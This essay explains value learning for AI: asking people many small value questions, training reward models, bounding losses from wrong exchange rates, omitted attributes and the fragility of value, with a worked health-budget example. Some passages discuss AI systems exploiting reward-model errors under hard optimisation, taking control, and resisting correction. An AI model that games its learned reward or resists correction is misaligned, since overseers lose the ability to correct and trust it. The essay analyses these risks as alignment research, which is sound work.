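# Specifying what AI systems should aim for by asking people many small value questions

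## Teaching a machine what people want by asking them questions

Value learning is a family of methods for giving an artificial intelligence (AI) system its goals. Developers train today's most capable systems rather than programming them line by line. A learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the system so that it scores better on some measure, and the choice of measure largely determines what the finished system will do. An objective is whatever developers train or instruct a system to bring about, expressed as a ranking of outcomes or actions. In value learning, developers gather evidence of what people want and have the system learn the ranking from it, rather than writing the ranking themselves.

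Evidence of what people want can be behaviour, such as what they buy or click on, or answers to questions. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then both at the AI company OpenAI, proposed relying on answers. They assumed that human values are too complex to describe with simple rules. By "values" they meant all of people's detailed preferences, not general goals like happiness.

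### Why not write the rules down?

In a 2018 talk in London, Askell, a philosopher by training, discussed the rule "do not harm someone needlessly", which nobody objects to. You break it if you push a man over while shaking his hand, but not if you push him to the ground because a car is about to hit him. People can tell these cases apart immediately, but a machine given only the rule lacks at least two things. It needs a way to recognise harm, which Askell compared to self-driving cars, where engineers can't just type in "stop at stop sign" but have to train the car to recognise a stop sign first. It also needs a way to determine when harm is justified, in every situation it might plausibly meet. The rule is therefore underspecified even though there is no moral disagreement about either case.

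People can judge a particular case even when they can't say precisely why they judged it that way. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, give the example of deciding whether a picture contains a bus. A learning algorithm can find the pattern in many such judgments, so nobody has to state it.

One part of Askell's example is out of date. A current language model (a system trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more text) can tell the handshake from the car, and developers now steer such models partly with written principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) says that simply telling a model to be good or fair has worked remarkably well but gives no way to predict what the model will do in a new situation.

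*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence of how much room a rule's wording leaves for interpretation. The researchers turned the published principles of the AI company Anthropic into 56 rules and had five openly available models judge whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. A single dissenting model was enough to count as disagreement, and some of the rules are too vague for anyone to apply reliably, such as "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". But the paper finds the same vagueness in "minimize harm", which is close to Askell's own rule. A model may count only physical injury, or emotional and reputational injury too, and may switch between the two readings.

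Longer documents do not obviously solve this. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated over 300,000 requests that each force a choice between two legitimate values, and found more than 70,000 on which twelve leading models diverged substantially. They designed the requests to be difficult, so this share is a poor guide to how often models diverge in everyday use. Stronger evidence comes from a test in which they gave three models the full text of OpenAI's specification and asked whether particular replies complied with it. Any two of the three agreed only about 70% of the time. Askell is now a lead author of *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the document Anthropic uses in training its models. It favours cultivating judgement over strict rules, and says it will probably be "unclear, underspecified, or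 even contradictory" in some cases.

Part of what is missing is the relative weight of different values. A model can interpret "avoid harm" and "be helpful" correctly and still have no way to determine how much help would make up for how much harm. Somebody has to supply those weights, and the proposal is to get them from people's answers.

### Ask, train, optimise

In the scheme that Irving and Askell describe, researchers ask people many questions about whether something the AI system might do or bring about is better or worse. They train a model, now called a reward model, on the answers until it can predict what people would say about new cases. Then they optimise the AI system against those predictions. The system proposes actions, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. If the reward model's predictions are wrong, the system ends up with a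 proxy, an objective that differs from the one its developers intended.

Researchers have to keep asking people questions as the system learns to do new kinds of things, because the reward model is only accurate where it has relevant data to generalise from. By 2019 the approach had worked in simple settings such as Atari games and basic robotics.

Asking people what is "better or worse" also mixes questions of fact with value judgements. A value judgement is an answer about what is better or worse, rather than what is the case. If researchers reward a system for making good statements, it will learn "rain falls from clouds" along with "many people dislike rain". Irving and Askell hoped to draw the facts mostly from books and the internet and to keep the scarce human answers for value judgements. They also warned that facts and values do not separate cleanly. For instance, a system must recognise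 gender to apply a rule that mentions it, and they cite commercial classifiers that misidentified the gender of 1% of white men and up to 34% of black women.

*What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on how to define the behaviour we want from an AI system, gives two reasons to learn the system's objective from data: small errors in a hand-written objective can lead to bad results, and machine learning is good at finding the right hypothesis among a vast number. A reader objected that many different goals fit the same human actions, so somebody still has to specify how to interpret people who contradict themselves, and can get that wrong too. The author agreed. Anyone who infers goals from behaviour needs a theory of which actions were mistakes.

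Asking people directly replaces that theory with a simpler assumption, that what people say they want is more reliable than their other behavior. The essay's author, discussing a similar proposal, thought this assumption was better than most such assumptions but could still be false.

### When the answers are wrong

Irving and Askell did not expect direct answers to be reliably correct, and they gave four reasons.

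People are biased. They favour their own group and make well-known reasoning errors, and their quick answers mostly reflect intuition, where the researchers would also want some slow deliberation. People also lack knowledge. Whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice may depend on details of medicine and law that the person answering has never learned, and some questions require more specialisms than any one person has. People's mental capacity is limited too. Nobody, however well informed, can work out the best transit system for a city in their head.

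Their fourth, less familiar reason is that the correct answer may be local to a community. In a trust game, an investor hands money to a trustee, who decides how much to give back. The right thing may be to return at least half in one community and something different in another. Researchers could find the local norm by asking earlier players how much a trustee *should* return, rather than how much most trustees *do* return.

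Irving returned to the subject with colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists five weak points in human supervision. People's judgements are biased and shift with context, their values differ and conflict, their attention is limited, they struggle to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and they cannot verify work beyond their expertise. Bias and missing knowledge remain problems, and volume has become a separate one because AI systems now produce far more behaviour than people can look at.

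An answer can be wrong only if there is a right one. Irving and Askell define the right answer as the one you would give if someone had pointed out your biases in a way that helped you avoid them, you had access to all the knowledge in the world, and you could think for as long as you liked. Philosophers call this state reflective equilibrium. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a similar standard, a judge with unlimited ability to reflect on the decision.

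There are good reasons to doubt that the definition picks out a single answer. Irving and Askell quote the economist Robert Sugden, who denies that a human being is a perfectly rational agent wrapped in an error-prone psychological shell. If he is right, stripping away the errors may not leave anything definite behind. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, the author accepts that the goals a person settles on may depend on which of two convincing moral arguments they happen to hear. One participant hoped that this would rarely overturn anything a person now considers very important. Even ideal reflection would leave people disagreeing on some questions. On those questions, Irving and Askell want a system to recognise the disagreement and either choose something acceptable whichever side is right or hold off.

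The definition is still useful because researchers can approximate it. They can give people more facts, more time or a warning about a known bias, and see whether their answers change.

### How many answers?

Irving and Askell could not rule out needing thousands or even tens of thousands of people to complete millions or possibly tens of millions of short interactions. If the low ends of those ranges go together, and the high ends do too, each person would complete about a thousand interactions. At half a minute each, these would take a little over eight hours. That is a modest burden for one person, so the difficulty lies in recruiting, training and checking so many people.

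In her talk, Askell supported the estimate by analogy with other learning systems rather than deriving it. Simple image classifiers were trained on thousands of pictures, and AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, played nearly 5 million games against itself. The analogy doesn't show that human values are about as hard to learn as Go. More answers average out random noise but not a bias that most people share, as Askell acknowledged when a questioner pressed her on data quality. If the data are badly biased, more of them may not help.

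The number could also turn out lower, because one reason covers many cases. Askell asked her audience whether they would rather eat an omelette or 1,000 hot dogs. Once a system has learned that people like to eat a certain amount at a meal, nobody needs to ask that question or thousands of others like it. Current language models have already learned a great deal about such preferences from text, so people should only have to answer questions that the text doesn't cover or answers inconsistently.

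Actual exercises have been much smaller. According to He and colleagues, around 1,000 American adults in Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project submitted over 1,100 statements about how AI should behave and cast over 38,000 votes. The developers then rewrote the popular statements as principles, which reintroduces the problem of interpretation.

### Large questions and small ones

No one can answer the question "What do humans want?", and asking a million people would not help. Askell proposed splitting it into smaller questions whose answers together settle it, a method called decomposition. The original large question is the root question, and the smallest ones, which a person can answer directly, are leaf questions. Her example of a leaf question was whether it is better to save 20 minutes of someone's time or 10.

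Anybody can answer that, because both options offer the same good and one offers more of it. The things an objective counts, such as hours saved or years of life, are its attributes. Askell's leaf involves only one attribute, so the person answering never has to weigh one against another. A system could learn a million leaves like it and still be unable to choose between two different goods.

Another of Askell's examples is whether it is better to give a particular family medicine or books. This choice involves two attributes, health and entertainment, but if the family badly needs the medicine, a rough sense of priorities is enough to decide. The hard leaf questions weigh minutes against years of life. To answer them, a person needs an exchange rate, meaning how much of one attribute is worth giving up for a unit of another.

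Suppose a government can cut 20 minutes from a form that a million people have to fill in, saving about 38 years in total. How many years of life, if any, would it be right to give up for that? People can understand the question and still have very little idea of the number. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish judgements like spotting a bus from ones where human judgement is systematically flawed, and even a very short question can belong to the second group. Breaking a question into pieces helps when the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, and this should be tested for each piece.

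Two cases are worth following through the whole procedure. One is trading years of life against small savings of time, and the other is a public health budget. In the second case, a health ministry must divide a fixed annual budget between, say, vaccination, hip replacements and treatment for depression. The root question is "How should we divide the money?" Some of the leaf questions under it are factual, such as how many infections a vaccine will prevent, and others are value judgements, such as how bad it is to live for a year with severe hip pain.

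Health economists already have a unit for this, the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY). QALYs are years of life multiplied by a weight, which is 1 for full health, 0 for a state as bad as death, and negative for states worse than death. Ten years at a weight of 0.7 make seven QALYs. The weight is an exchange rate between length of life and health, and economists commonly estimate it by asking people.

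### Where the machines come in

People will be unable to make some judgements unaided, even after those judgements are split into smaller ones. Askell gave the example of a large set of industrial robots. She could check whether one small action had one small result, but not whether the robots were doing a good job overall. Amplified oversight, also called scalable oversight, means using AI to help people judge AI work that they could not judge well on their own. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes the challenge as combining humans and AI to supervise AI systems even as those systems surpass human experts. Askell and Irving favoured a version called debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge.

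In 2018, language models weren't good enough to debate, so researchers had people play the part of the AI debaters. Today researchers run debates between actual models, and AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda suggests human stand-ins only where language models can't yet carry out a procedure.

Models now do the splitting as well. In one of the methods tested by Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, a language model divides a task into subtasks, answers those it is confident about, and leaves the rest to a human rater, who can also edit the model's answers. On a set of questions about cultures around the world, the model answered 96% of the subtasks, so the raters mostly reviewed its answers rather than contributing their own. That may be acceptable for factual subtasks, where someone can check the answer against a source. It is more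 worrying for value judgements, because the researchers set out to collect the person's own answers.

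## Setting how precise the objective must be

The exchange rates that people supply will always be somewhat wrong. Before they start asking, researchers need to know how much error they can tolerate, because that determines how many people to ask and how carefully. The error factor, k, is the factor by which an exchange rate in the objective may differ from the right one. With a k of 2, the objective may count a year of life as worth twice as many saved hours as it should, or half as many.

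### A floor under the loss

Suppose the value of an option is a weighted sum of its attributes. The attributes are amounts that can't be negative, such as years of life gained, and each weight is how much a unit of that attribute matters. Suppose also that the proxy includes every attribute but has the wrong weights, and that its exchange rate between any two attributes is wrong by at most a factor of k. Then the option with the highest proxy score has at least 1/k of the value of the best option available.

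The proof takes three lines. V(x) stands for the true value of an option x, and P(x) for its proxy score.

1. Multiplying all the proxy weights by the same number doesn't change which option scores highest, so rescale them until the most undervalued attribute has exactly its true weight. Every proxy weight is then between 1 and k times the true one, and V(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ k·V(x) for every option.
2. Let b be the best option and c the option with the highest proxy score, so that P(c) ≥ P(b).
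3. Then V(c) ≥ P(c)/k ≥ P(b)/k ≥ V(b)/k.

The proof does not depend on how many options the system searches through, so the floor holds for very powerful systems as well as weak ones.

Losses close to the floor can happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the health ministry's budget can buy either 1,000 extra years of life through vaccination or 6,000 years free of severe hip pain through surgery. If a year with severe hip pain has a QALY weight of 0.7, removing the pain for a year is worth 0.3 QALYs, and surgery is the better buy, at 1,800 QALYs to 1,000. If the objective instead uses a weight of 0.85, surgery scores only 900, so the ministry spends everything on vaccination and gets 56% of the QALYs it could have had. The weight is only about a fifth too high, but the value of surgery depends on the gap between the weight and 1, which is half the size it should be. So k is 2, and the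 floor is 50%.

The guaranteed minimum is low when k is large. For example, if an objective treats a year of saved form-filling as worth half a year of life, and the right figure is a hundredth of a year, then k is 50 and the guaranteed minimum is 2%.

Researchers can also easily underestimate k. They might measure every attribute against a common yardstick, such as money, and find that each rate could be too high or too low by up to a factor of 2. If one attribute's rate is double its correct value and another's is half, the exchange rate between the two attributes is wrong by a factor of 4.

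The floor disappears if some attributes are harms. Suppose one programme does 10 units of good and 12 of harm, and another does 3 units of good and no harm. An objective that counts harm at half its true weight gives the first programme a score of 4 and the second a 3. So even with k at only 2, the first programme wins, although it leaves people worse off than doing nothing would. Researchers can sometimes restate a harm as a good, for example by counting years free of side effects. But this moves the zero point, so the floor becomes a share of a larger total, much of which people would have had anyway.

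### What a wrong weight costs a budget

Most spending has diminishing returns, which makes errors in the objective much less harmful. Suppose a ministry splits a budget of 100 between two goods with logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of spending on a good adds the same amount of value. If the two goods matter equally, the best split is 50 to 50, but an objective that overweights one by a factor of k leads to a split of k to 1.

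One way to express the loss is to find the smallest budget that would have done as well if the ministry had split it correctly. Under logarithmic returns, two splits are equally good when their two amounts multiply to the same number. A twofold error gives a split of 66.7 and 33.3, which is as good as 47.1 and 47.1. A budget of 94.3 would therefore have been enough, so the ministry has wasted 5.7% of its money. In general, an error by a factor of k wastes a share of 1 − 2√k/(1 + k).

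| Error factor k | Split of the budget | Wasted, logarithmic returns | Wasted at worst, constant returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 60 / 40 | 2.0% | 33% |
| 2 | 67 / 33 | 5.7% | 50% |
| 4 | 80 / 20 | 20% | 75% |
| 10 | 91 / 9 | 42.5% | 90% |
| 100 | 99 / 1 | 80% | 99% |

The last column shows the 1/k floor. The two columns differ because, near the best split, the last pound spent on each good adds about the same value, so moving a few pounds from one to the other loses almost no value. Adding more goods hardly changes the result. For any number of goods and any true weights, a twofold error wastes at most about 6% of the budget and a tenfold error at most 46%.

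These figures assume that the objective includes diminishing returns. An objective with perfect weights but constant returns would lead an AI system to put the whole budget into one good, which is the worst possible outcome if returns are truly logarithmic. Researchers therefore have to ask people both for an exchange rate and for how it changes when there is already a lot of one good and little of the other.

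### Leaving an attribute out

An omitted attribute has a weight of zero in the objective, so its exchange rate is infinitely wrong and the floor is zero. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who gives a robot an objective that includes only some of the attributes the person cares about. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. They prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective.

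Their example is a website that ranks content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. When the objective contains only revenue and engagement, optimising it first raises true value, then lowers it below its starting point. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers include.

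They also prove that the loss can be as large as you like under two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad, which is guaranteed if benefits diminish while costs keep rising. Second, the unmentioned attribute must be able to fall very low. The second condition matters a great deal. If none of the website's four attributes could fall below zero, optimising an equal mix of two of them would end at a total of about 14 when the best possible total is 20, a serious but not catastrophic loss.

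The philosopher Sven Neth makes this objection in *Against Proxy Optimization*, using an example in which people care about happiness and beauty but measure only happiness. The best achievable combination is worth about 6.6, while optimising happiness alone leads to an outcome worth about 4.25, with no beauty. That is worse for people who started with 3 units of each, but slightly better for people who started with 2 of each. Neth adds that the first condition rules out any way of valuing outcomes that sets a limit on how bad things can get, though omissions from the objective can clearly do harm on those views too.

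He proposes a simpler condition, which he calls Actual Balance. It holds when some attribute the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and any world with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than today's. Fully optimising the proxy must then make the world worse than it is today. A health ministry can apply this test without any mathematics. If its objective counted only deaths prevented, hip surgery would eventually get almost no funding. The ministry can ask whether a health service without hip surgery would be worse than the present one, even if it prevented as many deaths as the money could buy. If it would, the ministry has to include pain in its objective before it worries about the precision of anything else.

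Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two fixes. The robot can hold the unmentioned attributes constant, or the person can replace the objective at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that matter most at that moment. Together, these lead to the best possible state in their model. But Neth points out that the person would need to know how much every attribute matters in every state, and people use proxies because they don't know this. His fallback is to stop optimising when things start getting worse. For that, people need to know only whether things are getting better or worse, but the system must let them stop it.

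### When nothing limits the exchange rates

An objective can include every attribute and still go badly wrong if k has no limit. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Dovetail Research, considers a case where researchers train an agent, check that its values pass some test of similarity to human values, and then let it optimise the world with ever more power. The paper calls the agent's values catastrophic if human value ends up at its lowest possible level whatever optimisation method the agent uses. It sets out three tests and works out when catastrophic values could pass them.

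For a world with a finite number of states, one test passes an agent if its values match human values exactly on all but a small fraction of those states. If people regard no state as perfect, catastrophic values can pass as soon as the test permits a single mismatch. Suppose an agent controls two railway switches, which gives four possible states, one of them a crash. If the agent rates the crash as perfect and the other three states exactly as people do, it is wrong about only one state in four, but it will cause the crash. If people do regard some states as perfect, catastrophic values can pass only if the test permits at least one more mismatch than there are perfect states, because a catastrophic agent must also undervalue every perfect state.

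Another test applies to a continuous world, such as the positions of many atoms in a box. The agent passes if its values rarely differ from human values by more than a small tolerance. Catastrophic values can pass however small the tolerance and however rare the permitted exceptions. Roughly, you can construct such values by taking human values and adding a spike of high value at the worst state, so narrow that random sampling would almost never hit it.

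Both tests limit how often the agent is wrong but not how badly. Researchers often report the percentage of comparisons on which a reward model agrees with people, and this figure has the same weakness. A model could agree with people on 99% of comparisons and still have an enormous k on the remaining 1%.

The remaining test requires the agent to care about every attribute that people care about and always to count more of an attribute as better, but it lets the agent trade the attributes off at any rate. The frontier is the set of outcomes from which no attribute can rise unless another falls. For any point on the frontier, however little people value it, some agent that passes the test will drive the world there. The paper's example is a restaurant agent that cares about the number of meals it serves and about customer satisfaction. It could buy the cheapest ingredients, serve as many meals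 as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely, and it would still pass because it prefers satisfied customers, other things being equal. The test does guarantee that the agent ends up on the frontier, which includes the worst outcome of all only when the set of possible outcomes has an unusual shape.

A limit on k would exclude many of these agents. Cross and colleagues illustrate different exchange rates with people who value 2a + b and an agent that values a + 2b. The people would give up two units of b for a unit of a, and the agent would give up only half a unit, so k is 4. If neither attribute can be negative, the people still get at least a quarter of the best available value. If a and b are goods with logarithmic returns that share a budget, the error wastes about 21% of the money.

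The paper proves that some catastrophic values pass the tests, but it doesn't estimate how likely training is to produce them, and it describes the spiked example as "not particularly natural". To estimate that probability, you would have to assume something about which values training tends to produce. The obvious assumption is that it favours simple ones, but the estimate could then be high or low depending on how you measure simplicity. The paper recommends systems that optimise less hard, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the top fraction of options instead of taking the best. A quantilizer choosing from the top 10% of a million options would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of picking any single spike.

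### Errors where nobody asked

The spike is artificial, but training on people's answers can produce something similar. The answers cover some situations well and others hardly at all, so a reward model can be badly wrong about the rarely covered ones without its average error rising much. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) studied when a low average error is enough. They measure the damage as regret, which is 0 when the trained system behaves as well as possible and 1 when it behaves as badly as possible.

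The researchers show that if the training data give every situation and action some chance of appearing, a low enough average error will keep regret below any limit you choose. But the permitted error shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest situation and action in the data. If that probability is one in a million, the average error has to be below about a millionth of the regret limit. They also show that this requirement can't be relaxed by much.

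If researchers fix the average error in advance instead, many realistic datasets give no guarantee. A dataset fails if some bad way of behaving involves only situations that are rarer in the data than the permitted error. The reward model can then score that behaviour very highly with almost no loss of accuracy, and optimisation will lead the system to it. Sometimes no dataset would help. For example, if the permitted error is 1% and there are a hundred bad ways of behaving that don't overlap, they can't all make up more than 1% of the data. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain when developers penalise a system for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, as they usually do.

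Lukas (2025), a summary by the first author, uses a chatbot as its example. The chatbot's developers train a reward model to give low scores to harmful answers, such as instructions for building a bomb. But a chatbot can write a harmful answer in countless styles, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space, and some of these styles will be almost absent from the training data. The reward model may mistakenly give a high score to an answer in one of those styles, and the chatbot may learn to give that answer. Lukas notes that this is a worst-case analysis and that deep learning usually does better than its worst case. Experimenters have seen reward models fail under heavy optimisation, but it is an open question how much of the trouble with real systems this analysis explains.

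When people set a target, k has to hold for the options a system might actually choose, which may be unlike anything in the questionnaire. The three-line proof eases this requirement somewhat, because it uses the proxy's accuracy at only two options. The proxy must not overrate the option that wins or underrate the best one. Nobody knows in advance which options these are, but once the system has produced its winner, researchers can ask people about it. They can't check the best option this way if the system passed over it. Underrating the best option means missing an opportunity, whereas overrating a terrible one can lead to disaster, so researchers can check for the more dangerous error.

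### How exact do human values have to be?

Some people who work on AI risk believe that the objective of a very powerful system would have to be almost exactly right. In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, argued that human value is fragile. If you take an accurate description of what people value, change it a little and then optimise the world for the result, he claimed, people will find almost nothing of value in that world. In his examples, the description omits a single component. If it leaves out boredom, the ideal future might be the same excellent experience repeated for ever, and if it leaves out consciousness, there might be nobody to have the experience.

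The argument holds even if everyone is careful, because no one has a complete list of what people value or a way to check that a list is complete. In ordinary life, the things on the list tend to occur together with the things missing from it, so the omissions don't change any answer that people give. A powerful optimiser would go to extremes where the two no longer occur together.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, reaches a similar conclusion from moral philosophy. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best future that humanity could realistically achieve, and they argue that few futures qualify. Past societies practised slavery and subjugated women, and often the wrong wasn't obvious even to its victims. A million value judgements collected in such a society would have reproduced its blind spots. The essay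 describes a future that sounds wonderful, with a hundred billion happy people who are free to do almost anything and do no harm to nature. It then lists ways this future might still miss most of the available value. People might be wrong about how large a population should be, or about what makes a life go well. They might give digital minds too few rights, or so many that human values lose all influence.

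One of their models treats value as the product of several factors, so a single bad factor ruins the total. If there are five factors and each is a random number between 0 and 1, the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is only about 0.03. This calculation assumes random draws, which are a poor model of people trying to specify what they want. Suppose instead that the five factors compete for one budget, and that the objective includes all the right factors, with exchange rates that are off by at most twofold. The best split is the same as under logarithmic returns, and the worst arrangement of errors loses about a quarter of the value. Twofold errors can lose more than half of the value only if there are at least twelve factors. Omitting a factor is much worse, because the omitted factor gets no money and the product falls to zero.

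A more serious challenge comes from moral views on which value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use. On these views, a flourishing civilisation across the whole Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If the best use of resources is also far better than nearly all the others, as Forethought expects, then almost all resources must go to that use or to something very close. These views have no diminishing returns to limit the loss from mistakes, so the constant-returns column of the table applies. Guaranteeing a mostly great future would take a k of 2 or less, and guaranteeing 90% of the best would take a k of about 1.1. In either case, the requirement would have to hold for every attribute, including any that nobody has thought of yet.

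The essay finds that most views on which value has a ceiling are no more forgiving. On one such view, which adds up good things and bad things separately, a future falls short of mostly great if as little as one part in 10²² of its resources goes to bad things. This is an extreme version of the programme that did more harm than good. The essay is about how often the future would turn out well if nobody made a serious, coordinated effort to aim for the best. It doesn't estimate how well people would do if they made that effort but got their exchange rates slightly wrong.

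There are good reasons to doubt that small errors would do so much harm in practice. In the standard examples, a person writes a description and leaves something out entirely. Someone describing a face in words might forget the nostrils, but a model trained on pictures of faces will usually produce something that looks very much like a face. Learned values may likewise be slightly wrong everywhere without missing anything entirely. This is reassuring about a system's typical behaviour, but less so about a system that optimises hard, because hard optimisation tends to find the places where the learned model is wrong.

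The fragility argument also tends to assume that an AI system takes control suddenly and keeps its objective permanently. If people can keep correcting the system, the outcome depends on whether they do so faster than its influence grows. Companies and political systems already pursue goals that differ from what people want, and laws and social pressure partly correct them. How fast AI's influence would grow and how fast people could correct it are empirical questions that no theorem about proxies can settle.

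In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was then about to join Anthropic, grants the fragility claim for an AI that pursues long-term outcomes of its own and optimises for them extremely hard. If such an AI's values aren't exactly right, he accepts that the result will be a roughly worthless world. But he doesn't think anyone should be building such a system. He wants AI that follows instructions safely, which above all means refusing to seize power or resist correction. That takes a motivation about actions, which he thinks can tolerate more error than a goal for the whole future.

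He compares two tasks for an image model. Recognising cats in unfamiliar photographs requires a roughly correct concept of a cat, and current models are good at it even though they make some mistakes that no human would. Producing the most cat-like image possible requires a much more accurate concept, because the search will find images that the concept wrongly counts as cat-like. Refusing to act dishonestly is more like recognising cats. Suppose an AI has learned "schmonesty", a concept that agrees with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some strange cases. The AI may still refuse to lie when it matters, just as two honest people can disagree about odd hypothetical cases and both be trustworthy.

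Carlsmith acknowledges that people will want some systems to pursue long-term results, such as making money over ten years, and that a capable system under a set of prohibitions may find a harmful route that none of them covers. If the prohibitions have too little weight, the system will break them when the stakes are high, and if they have too much, it will be too cautious to be useful. He thinks relying on smarter-than-human systems with strange motives is extremely dangerous, even if it might work. But he has not seen an argument that a slightly wrong motive to follow instructions would lead to catastrophe, as a slightly wrong goal for the future might.

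His argument greatly changes how precise elicited values need to be, but the exchange rates are still necessary. The weight of a prohibition is an exchange rate between breaking a rule and achieving a result. A system that faithfully follows the instruction "divide the health budget well" still needs an estimate of how bad a year of hip pain is.

### Choosing a target

So a sensible k depends on what the system will do with the objective. If it will rank ten budgets that a ministry's staff have drawn up, people can look at every option, and the strange ones that a reward model might overrate never come up. If it will design budgets freely, the researchers need some reason to believe that k holds well beyond the questions they asked.

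They should also ask what the objective leaves out and how low those things could fall, because precise weights on everything else can't make up for an omission. Where the objective includes harms, the 1/k floor doesn't apply, and even a twofold error needs separate study. If the exchange rates will come from comparisons with a common yardstick, the target for each comparison must be stricter than the target for the final rates. A k of 2 between any two attributes requires each to be within a factor of about 1.4 of its correct value, measured in the yardstick.

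How precise the objective must be depends partly on whether anyone would notice it failing and could stop the system in time. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can know in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm. They also argue that some gap between what developers intend and what a trained system does is inevitable, so developers need a fixed limit on how hard they optimise. Their argument covers gaps that nobody has characterised mathematically. A reliable bound on k would characterise the gap, at least where value is a weighted sum of goods with none left out. Without such a bound, the case for a limit on optimisation is strong.

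The last step is to decide how much loss is acceptable and what to measure it against. Neth separates the loss relative to the best possible outcome from the loss relative to the status quo. An objective with a k of 5 might benefit a ministry that divides its money by habit, but could harm one that already divides it well. Suppose a ministry is willing to waste a tenth of its budget compared with the best possible division. If returns are logarithmic and the objective reflects this, a k of about 2.5 is good enough. If returns are constant and the ministry wants a guarantee, it needs a k of about 1.1.

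## Breaking a public health decision into smaller questions

Suppose a health ministry can spend its fixed budget on childhood vaccination, hip replacement and shorter waits at clinics. To divide the budget well, the ministry needs to ask how much good another £1 million would do in each programme. Each of these questions splits into questions of fact and value judgements. The answers in this table are invented.

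| Leaf question | Kind | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many child deaths would £1 million of vaccination prevent? (D) | Fact | 1.25 |
| How many more years would each of those children live? (Y) | Fact | 80 |
| How many months of severe hip pain would £1 million of surgery relieve? (P, in years) | Fact | 7,200, or 600 years |
| How many minutes would £1 million spent on clinics save? (M, in hours) | Fact | 6 million, or 100,000 hours |
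| How bad is a year of severe hip pain? (b) | Value | As bad as losing 0.3 years of healthy life |
| Does a year of life count for more if a child gets it? (a) | Value | No, so a = 1 |
| Should people who are worse off come first? (g) | Value | No, so g = 1 |
| What is an hour saved in a waiting room worth? (t) | Value | Half an hour of healthy life |

One formula joins the leaves:

value = a·g·D·Y + b·P + t·M

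For brevity, this example counts only the children who would otherwise die as worse off, so g multiplies only their years. With these answers, £1 million buys the equivalent of 100 years of healthy life through vaccination, 180 through hip replacement and about 6 through shorter waits.

Returns diminish, so D, P and M fall as a programme receives more money. The ministry can therefore treat each million as a separate option, rank the options by value per pound, and fund them from the top until the money runs out. Morton (2017) describes this rule in *Multiattribute value elicitation* and says it works well for budgets, especially when there are many options.

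Some leaves need much more care than others. Shorter waits overtake hip replacement only if an hour in the waiting room is worth about 16 hours of healthy life, some 30 times the answer in the table. For this choice, the value of an hour could therefore have an error factor (k) of 30 without changing the order. But vaccination overtakes hip replacement once a times g passes 1.8, and modest answers of 1.35 for each are enough. Those two leaves can also overlap. Someone might give children's years extra weight because a child who dies has had the shortest life, and then give priority to the worst off for the same reason, which would count that reason twice.

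### When adding is legitimate

Trees like this one come from decision analysis, a branch of management science that helps people make hard choices by breaking them into parts. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the theory in a 1976 textbook. Analysts score each option on each attribute and take a weighted sum. The trees can get large. One study for the US Air Force used 134 attributes to compare 43 proposed systems.

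Adding is legitimate only if the attributes don't interact in people's preferences. According to Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, the exact condition for three or more attributes is that the rate at which a person would trade some attributes for others must not depend on the levels of the rest. A weighted sum can't represent the preferences of someone who feels that an hour saved in a waiting room is worth nothing compared with pain relief while children are still dying of measles, but would be worth something once the deaths had stopped.

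If the condition holds, some sum will rank the options correctly, but analysts can still arrive at the wrong one. Smith and Dyer imagine a person who values a life at its quality multiplied by the square root of its length, with income held constant. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a correct sum exists. An analyst asks which quality of life is halfway between 0.2 and 1, and the person says 0.6. The correct sum depends on a different halfway point, where the person would give up as many years to improve from 0.2 to that point as to improve from that point to 1. This point is about 0.45, because someone with 50 years left would give up 40 of them for either improvement. An analyst who uses 0.6 in the sum may rank lives in the wrong order.

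The mistake arises because better health is worth more to people who will live longer. Smith and Dyer therefore recommend also checking whether the value of improving one attribute depends on the levels of the others. In an extreme case from Morton, extending a life by zero years is worthless however good the health, but adding separate scores for length and health would still give points for the health. QALYs avoid this by multiplying quality of life by length. The ministry's formula also multiplies quantities that concern the same people, such as the number of children saved and the years each one gains. It adds only across programmes.

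### Getting the weights from swings

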